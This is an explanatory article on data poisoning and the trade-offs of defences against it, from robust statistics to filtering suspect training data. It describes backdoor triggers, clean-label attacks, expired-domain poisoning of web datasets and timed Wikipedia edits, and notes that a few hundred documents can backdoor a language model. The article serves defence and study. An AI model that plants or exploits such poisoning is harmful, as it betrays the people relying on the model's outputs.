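# Defences against data poisoning: what they cost in accuracy, fairness and privacy, and what this means for high-risk systems

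## Data poisoning and how defences against it are judged

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data. An attacker adds or alters examples so that the finished model behaves as the attacker wants, for example by letting certain spam through or misreading a particular road sign. Most defences delete suspicious examples, give them less weight, or limit any one example's influence on the model. No defence can identify malicious examples with certainty, so each also discards or weakens some legitimate data, and the model can end up less accurate, less fair or more expensive to build. These drawbacks matter most in high-risk systems, where errors can seriously harm someone's health, safety or rights.

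Poisoning works because of how models learn. Most of the research concerns classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. A classifier starts from a stock of examples, each of them an input with a label: an email marked "spam" or "not spam", a photograph marked "stop sign". Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, until its answers agree with the labels as well as they can across the whole stock. Nothing in that procedure checks where an example came from, and a false example pulls on the parameters just as a true one does. (Evasion is a different attack, in which the attacker leaves training alone and disguises an input to the finished model.)

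### Where outsiders can reach the data

Few organisations produce all of their own training data, and the largest datasets come from the open web. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied how an attacker could get bad examples into such a dataset, a step that earlier work had mostly assumed. Image collections such as LAION-400M are distributed as lists of web addresses with captions, and users download the images themselves. Some of the domains expire before the download, and whoever buys an expired domain decides what its addresses return. The group calculated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M for $60, and between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of ten datasets for $1,000. Earlier experiments had found that poisoning 0.01% of the data was often enough for an attack to succeed, but they let the attacker write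 the captions as well, which a buyer of domains cannot do.

Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way, because the snapshots that model developers download record its articles in a predictable order. An attacker can therefore make a false edit just before the snapshot reaches an article. Volunteers undo vandalism within minutes on average, but the false edit stays in the training data.

Users are another source. Every time someone presses "not spam", an email service gains a free label, and spammers can open accounts and do the same. Labels also come from paid workers, whom a developer may hire through a contractor and never meet. A dishonest worker can change labels without altering the inputs. In computer security, companies pool suspicious files in shared databases that anyone can upload to. Antivirus programs label the files, which are then used to train malware detectors.

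Retraining a model on live data gives an attacker repeated chances to poison it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this risk for detectors that watch industrial plants for sabotage. Sensor readings drift as equipment ages, so operators often retrain the detector on recent readings. An attacker who feeds in the signals of a corrupted sensor during that period can train the detector to treat such signals as normal, so that the real attack goes unnoticed. Operators can refuse to retrain, but the detector then slowly goes out of date.

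### What attackers want

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, divide poisoning attacks by aim.

Some attackers want to degrade a model's general performance so badly that its owner has to stop using it. In an early demonstration in 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled only 1% of the training messages could make the spam filter SpamBayes useless. As Vassilev and colleagues describe it, the attack padded spam with long runs of words from ordinary correspondence. The messages were correctly labelled as spam, but the filter learned from them that ordinary words were signs of spam and began to block legitimate mail.

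Other attackers want the model to give the wrong answer on one chosen input or a handful, and are content for it to work normally otherwise. Nelson and colleagues also ran attacks of this kind, which kept a victim from receiving specific emails. The target can also be a whole category of people or things. These subpopulation attacks need more poison for larger groups, so a small group can be attacked with little poison.

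A backdoor is behaviour learned from poisoned data that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. The first published example, BadNets in 2017, placed a small patch on some of the training images and changed their labels to a class of the attacker's choosing. The trained classifier then assigned images bearing the patch to that class. Later experiments on face recognition used sunglasses and earrings as triggers, which an attacker could simply wear.

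The poison fraction, the share of the training data that the attacker controls, differs widely between these attacks. Degrading a whole model by falsifying labels may take a large share, but a backdoor can take far less. In a language model, 250 documents can be enough to plant one.

Poisoning attacks also differ in whether the attacker controls the labels. A label-flip attack changes only the labels, so a second person checking them could in principle catch it. Clean-label attacks defeat that check because the altered examples keep labels that look correct. One method makes tiny changes to a photograph of a dog until the model's internal representation of it resembles that of one particular cat photograph. A human still sees a dog and labels it "dog". A model trained on that example learns to associate similar representations with dogs, so it misclassifies the cat. Clean-label backdoors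 generally need more poisoned examples than backdoors with false labels, but the attacker doesn't need to control the labelling or have access to the stored data.

### How a few bad examples move a boundary

A simple spam filter might classify emails only by how many suspicious words they contain. Its training data contain five legitimate emails, with 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 such words, and five spam emails, with 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11. The filter computes the average for each class, 3 and 9, and puts its decision boundary (the point at which its answer changes) halfway between them, at 6. It classifies all ten emails correctly.

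Now suppose an attacker changes two labels, so that the spam emails with 7 and 8 suspicious words count as legitimate. The legitimate class then has seven emails with an average of 30/7, or about 4.3, suspicious words, and the spam class has three with an average of 10. The boundary moves up to about 7.1, so spam with seven suspicious words reaches the inbox.

Adding messages can work even better for the attacker than relabelling them. If the original labels are restored and the attacker inserts two emails with 20 suspicious words each, both marked "not spam", the legitimate average rises to 55/7, about 7.9. The boundary moves to about 8.4, and spam with seven or eight suspicious words gets through. The two emails shift the average so much because they lie far from the rest of their class, which also makes them easy to spot. A defender could delete every email marked "not spam" that has more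 than ten suspicious words, and the boundary would return to 6. But the same rule would delete a genuine email from a pharmacist or a debt adviser who uses many of those words for work.

Real models have millions of parameters or more, and their boundaries have far more complicated shapes, but the mechanism is the same. Cinà and colleagues illustrate it with poisoned examples that rotate the line separating stop signs from speed-limit signs.

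A small extension of the filter shows why a backdoor can leave ordinary performance unchanged. Suppose the filter also checks for a nonsense string that no normal email contains. A message's score is now its number of suspicious words, minus a weight *w* if the string is present, and the filter blocks any message that scores above 6. Clean data never contain the string, so they don't affect the choice of *w*. The attacker supplies a few spam emails that contain the string and are labelled "not spam". Training can fit these examples by setting *w* to 6, after which spam with 11 suspicious words and the string scores 5 and gets through. Messages without the string score the same as before, so an owner who tests the filter on ordinary mail will find nothing wrong.

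In a neural network the separation is rarely so perfect, because the parameters that respond to the trigger also affect how the model handles other inputs, but it can still be close enough for the poisoned model to pass inspection. Defending is also harder than the toy example suggests. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features in the data without some further assumption about the attack. A defence therefore has to assume something about what poisoned data look like, and it will wrongly treat clean data that fit the assumption as poisoned.

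### Documented incidents

Few poisoning attacks have been documented outside the laboratory. Vassilev and colleagues list three real cases and accept that poisoning is difficult to carry out in practice, because the attacker needs some control over training.

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot on Twitter, in March 2016 and withdrew it within 24 hours. According to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, Tay used its conversations as training data, and users of the message board 4chan coordinated to fill those conversations with racist abuse until Tay directed similar language at people who had not provoked it. It is not entirely clear how much of this behaviour was learned, because Tay would also repeat a user's words on command. The Hacker News (2016), in *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay*, reported that some of the offensive tweets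 were repeated in this way, that others were Tay's own, and that Microsoft had not disclosed the exact flaw.

The Gmail case is better documented. Bursztein (2018), who worked at Google, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam" to shift the filter's boundary in their favour. He counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. The NIST taxonomy places the Gmail attacks at about the time of Tay, but Bursztein's dates are first-hand. He calls them attempts and gives no figure for how far any of them succeeded.

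In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Somebody had used an automatic tool to generate many mutated copies of a single ransomware file and uploaded them to VirusTotal, a shared malware database. Most of the copies would not run, but MITRE ATLAS records that several antivirus vendors still classified them as the ransomware, and so added broken files to their examples of that family. The uploader, who remains unknown, did not have to falsify any labels, because the vendors' own systems assigned them.

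All three attacks took place after release and relied on the model continuing to learn from what outsiders sent it. None of these accounts includes a measurement of how much accuracy a model lost. Carlini and colleagues, writing in 2023, knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. Almost all the evidence about how much damage poisoning does, and about the drawbacks of preventing it, comes from experiments and depends on what the experimenters chose to measure.

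### What experiments measure

Most evaluations of defences report two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, unattacked test inputs that the model gets right. The attack success rate is the share of the attacker's intended inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. When an attacker tries to degrade the model's general performance, clean accuracy measures the harm directly, and an owner who monitors it will usually notice. Clean accuracy gives almost no warning of backdoors or attacks on chosen targets, and only the attack success rate shows whether a defence against them has had any effect.

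A defence's measured attack success rate depends on the attack used to test it. A defence that stops known backdoors may fail against an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence. Vassilev and colleagues complain that new defences often look very powerful and then quickly prove weak against attacks their designers had not foreseen. They want researchers to try to break the defences they propose, but this is slow work and many skip it. A low attack success rate is therefore weak evidence for a defence that has not faced an adaptive attack, and a comparison of costs that relies on it will make the defence look better than it is.

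Clean accuracy has a different fault. It is an average, so it can hide a large loss for a small group. In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 inputs, 950 come from a majority group and 50 from a minority. Before a defence is applied, the model gets 96% of the majority and 80% of the minority right, for an overall accuracy of 95.2%. The defence happens to remove many of the training examples that resembled the minority, and accuracy on the minority falls to 50% while accuracy on the majority stays the same. Overall accuracy falls to 93.7%, a loss of 1.5 points that looks tolerable even though the loss for the minority is 30 points. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group the model serves worst, would have shown the larger loss. Measuring it requires choosing the groups in advance and having enough test examples from each, and many poisoning experiments meet neither condition.

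### The price of a defence and the damage that remains

"The cost of the defence" can mean several things, and treating them as one causes much confusion. The table illustrates them with invented figures for the clean accuracy of one model, trained four times, when the attacker aims to degrade its overall performance.

| | Clean training data | Poisoned training data |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95% | 70% |
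| With the defence | 93% | 90% |

The defence lowers accuracy from 95% to 93%, and the owner loses these two points whether or not anyone attacks. An attack lowers accuracy by a further three points, to 90%, because the defence does not prevent all the damage. An author who compares 95% with 90% and attributes all five points to the defence has included harm done by the attacker. Someone who tests only on poisoned data sees the defence raise accuracy from 70% to 90%, and may wrongly conclude that it never reduces accuracy.

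Whether the defence is worth having depends on how likely an attack is. The defence raises accuracy by 20 points under attack and lowers it by two points otherwise. If *q* is the chance that the training data contain poison, the expected gain is 20*q* and the expected loss is 2(1 − *q*), which are equal when *q* is 1/11, or about 9%. Below that, the defence reduces accuracy on average. This calculation treats every error as equally bad, which is a poor assumption for a high-risk system because errors chosen by an attacker may do far more harm than random ones. For a backdoor, accuracy would reveal very little about the remaining damage, which would have to be measured by the attack success rate.

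One defence that Carlini and colleagues propose shrinks a dataset even when nobody has tampered with it. The maintainer publishes a cryptographic hash of every image, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all, and the downloading software rejects any image whose fingerprint no longer matches. This stops the buyer of an expired domain from swapping in new images, but it also rejects every image that a website has merely resized, cropped or saved in another format. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets in the study adopted the checks anyway.

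Defences can also cause harms that accuracy figures don't measure. The best known is unfairness, as in the example with the minority group. Carlini and colleagues repeat an earlier warning that filters applied without attention to context are likely to "censor and erase marginalized experiences".

Both poisoning attacks and the defences against them can harm privacy. In 2022 Cinà and colleagues knew of no poisoning attack aimed at privacy, but *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) cites work showing that poisoning can make a model much more vulnerable to membership inference, in which an outsider works out whether a particular record was in the training data. A defence that blocks such poisoning also protects privacy, but other defences reduce it. The simplest defence against swapped images would be to distribute the images themselves instead of a list of their web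 addresses. However, maintainers publish lists partly for privacy and copyright reasons, and distributed copies would stay in circulation after the owners had taken their photographs down.

The amount of computation a defence needs is easier to state, although papers often leave it out. One technique for recognising backdoored models begins by training thousands of other models for comparison. A well-funded laboratory can do this for a small classifier, but a hospital that wants to check a model it has bought probably cannot.

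Some defences also delay updates. Carlini and colleagues suggest countering false edits timed for a Wikipedia snapshot by holding back new content until moderators have had a chance to correct it, but this also delays honest corrections made in the same period. Bursztein advises comparing each retrained classifier with its predecessor and releasing it only if it performs well on a fixed set of curated examples. This is sensible, but it delays updates to a spam filter when a new kind of spam appears.

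### Choosing between imperfect options

One defence is seldom better than another on every measure, so the usual tool for comparing them is the Pareto front, the set of options that no other option beats on one measure without being worse on another. Suppose a developer can train a model without a defence, for 95% clean accuracy and a 90% attack success rate, or with one of three defences. A light filter gives 93% clean accuracy and a 10% attack success rate, a noisy training method gives 90% and 12%, and a strict filter gives 88% and 2%. The noisy method is worse than the light filter on both measures, so a developer who cares only about these two should not choose it. The other three options form the front, and the choice among them depends on how much worse a successful attack is than an ordinary mistake. Adding worst-group accuracy as a third measure might return the noisy method to the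 front, if it is more accurate for the minority group than the light filter is.

Vassilev and colleagues, writing for NIST, say that systems optimised for accuracy alone tend to do badly on robustness and fairness, while those optimised for robustness against attack may lose accuracy and fairness. They say it may not be possible to maximise all the attributes of trustworthy AI at once. In most cases there is no mathematically best trade-off, according to them, and organisations have to decide which attributes to prioritise for each use.

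The taxonomy makes its strongest claim about defences against evasion, where it describes the trade-off between robustness and accuracy as inherent. Its claims about poisoning are narrower. It says that models trained with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the results, may be less accurate, and that differential privacy and the clipping of updates usually lower accuracy when many parties train a model together. These findings about particular methods do not establish that every defence against poisoning must make a system worse on some other measure. A developer whose current system lies well inside the front can improve on one measure without losing anything on the others.

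Vassilev and colleagues want researchers to evaluate all the attributes of a new defence together and compare defences on a Pareto plot to find out which situation applies. They acknowledge that this makes evaluation more resource-intensive. They also report that the field lacks reliable benchmarks and that results from different papers routinely can't be compared because they rest on different assumptions. Two defences with reported accuracy losses of one point and three points may have been tested against different attacks, at different poison fractions and on different data, so the one with the smaller reported loss might not lose less accuracy under the same conditions.

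## Why robustness has a price even when estimating an average

Estimating an average is one of the simplest learning problems, so we can calculate how much accuracy a defence loses without relying on experiments that used different attacks and data. Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 measurements that follow a bell curve (a normal, or Gaussian, distribution) and wants to find the centre of the curve. Let the true centre be 0 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, be 1. About two-thirds of the measurements then lie between −1 and 1, and almost none lie more than 4 from the centre.

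### The mean, the median and the trimmed mean

The laboratory could use the mean, the sum of the measurements divided by their number, or the median, the middle value once they are in order. A trimmed mean is a compromise that discards a fixed number of the largest values and the same number of the smallest, then averages the rest. *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (2025) describes the mean and the median as the two extremes of this method, since discarding nothing gives the mean and discarding everything except the middle gives the median.

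On clean data the mean is the most precise of these. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is 1/√10,000, or 0.01. The median's is about 0.0125, because the median uses only the order of the measurements, not their distances from the centre. The ratio of the mean's squared error to the median's, called the median's relative efficiency, is about 0.64, so a laboratory that switches to the median needs about 57% more data to be equally precise. The 0.64 figure is for large samples; the simulation in *Asymptotics of estimators*, which used samples of 20 points, gave 0.69.

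The median's advantage is its breakdown point. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) defines this informally as the fraction of the observations an adversary would need to control to corrupt an estimate completely. The median's breakdown point is 50%, while the mean's is zero because a single extreme measurement can move it any distance. A trimmed mean breaks down once the poisoned points outnumber those it discards at one end.

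Now suppose that 5% of the 10,000 measurements are poison and sit at 10, ten standard deviations from the centre. The mean moves by 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, which is 50 times its standard error. The median must have 5,000 points below it, all from the 9,500 clean ones, because the poison is all above. It therefore moves to about 0.066, the point that exceeds 52.6% of the clean bell curve. If the attacker moves the poison to 1,000, the mean shifts by 50 and the median stays at 0.066.

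| Method | Breakdown point | Standard error on clean data | Efficiency | Shift caused by the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0% | 0.0100 | 100% | 0.500 |
| Trimmed mean, 5% off each end | 5% | 0.0101 | 97% | 0.113 |
| Trimmed mean, 10% off each end | 10% | 0.0103 | 94% | 0.089 |
| Median | 50% | 0.0125 | 64% | 0.066 |

The 5% trimmed mean discards all 500 poisoned points but still ends up further from the truth than the median. Because nobody knew in advance which end the attacker would choose, it also discards the 500 lowest clean measurements, which leaves the remaining clean data lopsided. These false positives account for the whole error of 0.113.

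A defender could avoid this by deleting only points more than five standard deviations from the median. This rule would remove all the poison here and would almost never delete anything from clean data. But an attacker who knows the rule can put the poison just inside the limit and move the mean by about 0.25. Tightening the limit to three standard deviations reduces this shift to about 0.16, but it also deletes about 27 of every 10,000 legitimate measurements.

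### An error that no method can avoid

No method can guarantee a smaller shift than the median's 0.066. To see why, suppose the true centre is either 0 or 0.132. The bell curves for these two centres overlap almost completely, and each has about 5.3% of its area outside the other. An attacker with five poisoned points for every 95 clean ones has just enough to fill that gap by adding points where the false curve is higher than the true one. The poisoned data then look the same in both cases, so the safest estimate is halfway between the two centres, which is wrong by 0.066 either way. Collecting more data doesn't reduce this error.

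The loss of efficiency on clean data, by contrast, is not inevitable. Beran (1977) constructed estimators that are as efficient as possible when the data follow the assumed curve and also robust to small departures from it, at least in the limit of very large samples. A laboratory that uses the median gives up 36% of its efficiency in exchange for a simple method with a high breakdown point.

A similar argument limits classifiers. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that if an attacker controls a share *b* of the training examples, no learner can guarantee an error rate below about *b*/(1 − *b*). A simplified version of the proof uses two spam rules that disagree about only one kind of email, which makes up a share *e* of ordinary mail. Clean examples of this kind make up (1 − *b*)*e* of the training data and are labelled correctly. The attacker uses the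 entire share *b* for emails of the same kind with the opposite label. When *b* equals (1 − *b*)*e*, half of these emails are labelled "spam" and half "not spam", whichever rule is true. The learner can then only guess between the rules, and a wrong guess gives an error rate of *e*, which equals *b*/(1 − *b*). This error rate is 5.3% when the attacker controls 5% of the training examples, 11.1% at 10%, and 25% at 20%.

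The limit holds for any amount of data and computing power, but only under demanding assumptions. The learner must succeed on every possible mix of inputs, including one where the disputed emails are exactly as common as the attacker needs. The rules it chooses between must include two that agree on some inputs and disagree on others, which is true of almost any useful classifier. The attacker can choose both the input and the label of each bad example, has unlimited computing power, and knows the correct rule, the mix of inputs and the state of the learning algorithm. Random mistakes are much less harmful. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) recounts that many algorithms can still learn to arbitrarily high accuracy when labels are flipped at random at any rate below one-half. The limit therefore applies to what a defence can guarantee in the worst case, and a real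 attack may do far less damage.

This limit also assumes that the classifier always gives the same answer to the same input. A classifier that tossed a coin for each disputed email would be wrong only half the time, whichever rule was true. Researchers knew by 1999 that randomisation could not reduce the guaranteed error below half of *b*/(1 − *b*), but with a realistic amount of data they could only reduce it to six-sevenths of *b*/(1 − *b*). *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) gives an algorithm that reaches half, so for a poison fraction of 5% the limit is now 2.6% instead of 5.3%. The classifier can report a probability instead of tossing a coin. An ordinary classifier can do about as well if no single input makes up a large share of the data.

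Blanc also studied a stronger attacker, who sees the clean dataset before choosing which share *b* of it to replace. The best guaranteed error is then 2*b* for a classifier with fixed answers and 1.5*b* for a randomised one. It falls to *b* if the learner also has a trustworthy sample of inputs, even without labels, which is a theoretical reason to keep a trusted set. Robustness and fairness can also be compatible. Blanc found that when the attacker can corrupt only labels, optimal robustness is nearly equivalent to multiaccuracy, a fairness requirement that a model's errors roughly cancel out within each of many groups.

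### Why many dimensions make the problem harder

Most training examples consist of many values, and the number of values per example is called the dimension, *d*. A small photograph can have thousands. Suppose each of the laboratory's 10,000 samples now has 400 independent measurements, each following the same bell curve as before. Small deviations across the 400 measurements add up, so a typical clean sample lies about √400 = 20 from the true centre, even though few of its individual values are unusual.

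An attacker can exploit this by making 5% of the samples equal to 1 on every measurement. Both a value of 1 and the resulting overall distance of 20 from the centre are ordinary, so checking either one would not reveal the attack. But the mean shifts by 0.05 on every measurement, for a total of 0.05 × 20 = 1, five times the error that chance alone would cause. Taking the median of each measurement separately is worse, since each median shifts by 0.066 and the total is about 1.3. Diakonikolas and colleagues explain in their 2016 paper that the error of this method generally grows in proportion to *b*√*d*. Some methods for combining model updates from many parties also take medians one value at a time. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the samples, has the same problem.

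An older method, the Tukey median, does avoid the growth with dimension. It finds a point that is close to the middle of the data from every direction. But there are too many directions to check, and the best known algorithms take time that grows exponentially with *d*. In 1997 Peter Huber, one of the founders of robust statistics, complained that the newer methods proven to withstand large amounts of bad data were impractical even for a table of about 2,000 rows and 50 columns. For decades, no known method for high-dimensional data was both accurate under attack and fast enough to use.

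### How the filter works

The 2016 paper showed that this choice was unnecessary for several common kinds of data. Its authors noticed that a small number of points can move the mean a long way only if they lie far out in roughly the same direction, and that this must increase the variance (the square of the standard deviation) in that direction. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017), in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, turned the idea into a usable filter:

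1. Calculate the mean of the data and how much they vary in each direction.
2. Find the direction in which they vary most. Standard software does this quickly, without trying every direction.
3. If the variance in that direction is no larger than clean data would produce, stop and return the mean.
4. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies from the centre along that one direction. Find a distance beyond which there are more points than the bell curve predicts, and delete everything further out.
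5. Repeat from step 1 with the points that remain.

In the example, the direction of largest variance is the diagonal along which all 400 measurements rise together. Clean samples mostly lie within 4 of the centre along this diagonal, while the poisoned samples lie at 20. The variance along it is about 20, whereas clean data of this size would reach at most about 1.4 in any direction. The filter cuts between the two groups and removes all 500 poisoned samples and practically no clean ones. On the next pass, no direction has unusually high variance, so the filter returns the mean of the 9,500 clean samples.

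An attacker who knows about the filter can place the poison closer to the clean data, but then it does less harm. To shift the mean by *s*, a poison fraction *b* has to lie *s*/*b* from the clean mean on average, which adds about *s*²/*b* to the variance. When *b* is 5%, a shift of 1 adds 20 to the variance and is obvious, while a shift of 0.1 adds only 0.2 and may escape notice. This calculation is the same in any number of dimensions. So is the guaranteed error for bell-curve data with a known spread, which is proportional to *b*√log(1/*b*), provided that the number of examples grows roughly in proportion to the dimension.

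In experiments run on a laptop, with a poison fraction of 10% and between 100 and 400 dimensions, the filter's error was almost identical to that of the mean of the clean points alone. The errors of the ordinary mean, the geometric median and simple outlier removal all grew with the dimension. However, the poison came from fixed distributions and did not adapt to the filter, so only the mathematical guarantee covers the worst case. Thresholds taken directly from the theory were also so cautious that the filter often removed nothing. The team therefore tuned them until the filter removed between half and one and a half times the expected amount of poison. A defender can do this only with some idea of how much poison there is.

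Results on real data were more mixed. A well-known study had shown that the two main directions of variation in the genes of 1,387 Europeans roughly reproduce a map of Europe. Adding a little poisoned data destroyed the map. The filter largely restored it, but also removed data from genuine people, particularly from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Only four people in the dataset were from Turkey, and Diakonikolas and colleagues thought it reasonable for a robust method to treat them as outliers. That is reasonable for recovering the overall shape of the map, but it would be a serious fault in a medical model used for Turkish patients. Filters for neural networks often search for a suspicious direction in a similar way.

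### Which losses have disappeared

Before 2016, a statistician who wanted robustness in high dimensions and an answer in reasonable time had to accept an error that grew with √*d*. This trade-off was due to the algorithms then available, and Oliveira, Rico and Thompson (2026), in *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation*, write that the past decade of research has overcome it. The error proportional to *b* itself will never disappear, because an attacker can make data with different true averages look the same.

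Other losses are harder to classify. The filter's error has an extra factor of √log(1/*b*) because the filter examines one direction at a time, and an attacker can hide poison among the few clean points that lie far out in that direction. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) gives an algorithm that removes this factor by examining several directions together, since a clean point is unlikely to be extreme in many of them at once. When the spread is known, the algorithm's error is within a factor of about 1.4 of the best any method could achieve. But the algorithm assumes that the attacker only adds points. If the attacker can also delete clean ones, there is evidence that no fast algorithm can avoid the extra factor.

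If the spread of the data differs between directions in an unknown way, fast filtering methods generally guarantee an error proportional to √*b* instead of *b*. For a poison fraction of 1%, that makes the guaranteed error bound ten times larger, ignoring constants. Oliveira and colleagues cite evidence that fast algorithms can't do much better unless the number of examples grows at least with the square of the dimension. This isn't proven, so a future algorithm might still remove the loss.

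Fast methods also tolerate less poison than the one-dimensional median. The estimator in *All-In-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean* (2020) has a breakdown point of about 28%. The guarantees of Oliveira and colleagues hold only if the defender discards less than a third of the data, and in their experiments the methods stopped working at about that limit.

### The price of not knowing how much poison there is

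A laboratory can calculate a median, or a good high-dimensional estimate, without knowing the poison fraction *b*. Stating how accurate the estimate is without knowing *b* is much harder. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (Luo and Gao, 2024) studies intervals that must contain the true centre with, say, 95% probability. If the laboratory knows *b*, the interval's width can shrink in proportion to 1/√*n* + *b*, where *n* is the number of measurements. If it knows only that *b* is at most 5%, the best possible width is proportional to 1/√log *n* + 1/√log(1/*b*), which is far larger.

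The laboratory needs this wider interval even when its data are perfectly clean. Normally it could halve the interval's width by quadrupling its data from 10,000 measurements to 40,000. If it has to allow for an unknown amount of poison, it must instead quadruple the logarithm of the number of measurements, which means going from 10,000 to 10,000⁴, or ten thousand trillion. The interval has to be this wide because clean data from one bell curve can look almost the same as poisoned data from another with a different centre. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar penalty in many dimensions, along with evidence that fast algorithms cannot achieve the smallest width that is theoretically possible. A laboratory with clean data can therefore have a very accurate estimate but be unable to show that it is accurate, unless it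 has some reason from outside the data to rule out poisoning.

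## Filtering suspect training data

A developer who cannot rule out poisoning can search for the poison and delete it before the model learns from it. A filter does this by scoring the training examples and removing the most suspect. The trimmed mean is a filter for single numbers, and the method that looks for directions of unusually high variance is a filter for long lists of them. Filters for photographs, recordings and text need an extra step at the start, because two pictures of the same dog can differ in every pixel. The whole process usually runs like this:

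1. Represent each example as a list of numbers that captures its content, usually by passing it through a neural network and recording the network's internal activity.
2. Give each example a score for how suspicious it looks.
3. Choose a threshold.
4. Remove every example that scores above it.
5. Train the model on the rest.

Accuracy suffers when clean examples disappear at step 4, but the first three steps decide how many of them do.

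### What each score assumes about poison

The simplest score is distance from the class centre. The filter averages all the examples labelled "dog", for instance, and removes those furthest from the average. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, explain that poison resembling clean data would hardly change the model, so an attacker has to use examples that differ from it. They describe several variations. One measures distance only along the line between the centres of two classes, since differences in other directions matter less for telling the classes apart. Another measures how far each example lies from its fifth-nearest neighbour. A third trains a model on all the data and removes the examples that the model fits worst. All of these methods rely on each poisoned example looking out of place on its own.

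Reject on Negative Impact (RONI) tests how a training example affects the model, regardless of what the example looks like. Nelson and colleagues proposed it alongside their attack on SpamBayes. The defender trains a model with and without the example, and rejects the example if it lowers accuracy on held-out data, which are labelled data kept out of training. In the toy spam filter described earlier, one message with 20 suspicious words marked "not spam" moves the boundary from 6 to about 7.4. Spam with seven suspicious words then gets through, so RONI rejects the message if the held-out mail resembles the original ten emails. A pharmacist's genuine email with 12 suspicious words moves the boundary only to 6.75 and causes no errors, so RONI keeps it, whereas the rule that deletes everything above ten suspicious words would remove it.

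RONI relies on each poisoned example noticeably reducing accuracy on ordinary inputs by itself. Backdoors and attacks on a few chosen inputs leave that accuracy almost unchanged, so RONI can easily miss them. It also requires a separate training run for every example or small batch, which is practical for a simple spam filter but not for a large neural network.

The spectral signatures method adapts the high-dimensional filter to neural networks. The defender trains a model on the suspect data and removes the examples whose internal representations lie furthest along the direction of greatest variation. The method assumes that the trigger leaves a stronger common signal than any natural difference within the class, but some poison provably leaves no such signal.

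Activation clustering starts from similar representations but divides each class into two groups and treats the smaller one as poison. It assumes that poisoned examples form a separate group and are a minority of their class. Natural subgroups can also fit this description. If a tenth of the "dog" photographs were taken in snow, the method might treat them as poison.

None of these assumptions is safe in general. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of five criteria for separating clean from poisoned data on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. No criterion was precise enough, and several did worse than random selection against at least one attack.

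### The arithmetic of a threshold

Suppose that 500 of 50,000 training images are poisoned. A filter catches 95% of the poisoned images and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones (its false positive rate). It removes 475 poisoned images and 2,475 clean ones, leaving 25 poisoned images in the data. The poisoned fraction falls from 1% to about 0.05%, but 84% of the removed images are clean. Clean images outnumber poisoned ones by 99 to 1, so even a low false positive rate removes many clean images.

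The developer can move the threshold, and the effect depends on how much the scores of clean and poisoned images overlap. The table assumes that both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width. The 95% and 5% figures then put the centres of the curves about 3.3 standard deviations apart, and this distance determines the other rows.

| Threshold | Clean images removed | Poisoned images removed | Poisoned images left |
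|---|---|---|---|
| Looser (1% false positives) | 495 | 416 | 84 |
| Original (5%) | 2,475 | 475 | 25 |
| Stricter (20%) | 9,900 | 496 | 4 |

Tightening the filter from the looser setting to the original one removes about 34 clean images for each additional poisoned image. Tightening it further to the stricter setting removes about 350 clean images for each, because the remaining poisoned images have scores typical of clean data.

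Many filters remove a fixed share of the data, such as the 5% of each class that Koh and colleagues removed in their tests, rather than aim for a particular false positive rate. In this example a 5% share is 2,500 images, so even a perfect scoring method would delete 2,000 clean images along with the 500 poisoned ones. If the data contained no poison, all 2,500 deletions would be mistakes. If a fifth of the data were poisoned, at least 7,500 poisoned images would remain. The right share depends on how much of the data is poisoned, which the developer usually doesn't know.

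### A filter for spoken commands

*Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) tested a complete filter on 85,511 one-second recordings of commands such as "left" and "stop". The simulated attacker added a quiet clap to 10% of the recordings in the largest class, a collection of miscellaneous words, and relabelled them "left". Without a defence, the attack succeeded 99.75% of the time.

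Because the attacker had falsified labels, the team used none to train the network that represents the recordings. The filter then sorted the recordings into 1,000 clusters and removed every recording whose label differed from the most common label in its cluster. After a second round of clustering, it had removed 99.7% of the poisoned recordings and 5.5% of the clean ones, and the attack success rate was 0.25%.

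The team also ran the filter on data that contained no poison. It removed 5.45% of the recordings, and accuracy fell from 94.6% to 93.8%, a loss of 0.8 points caused by the defence alone.

The number of clusters determines how strict the filter is. With a few large clusters, more recordings disagree with the majority, so the filter removes more data, both poisoned and clean, than it does with up to 10,000 small ones. The team chose 1,000 clusters because the removal of poisoned data had levelled off at more than 99% by that point.

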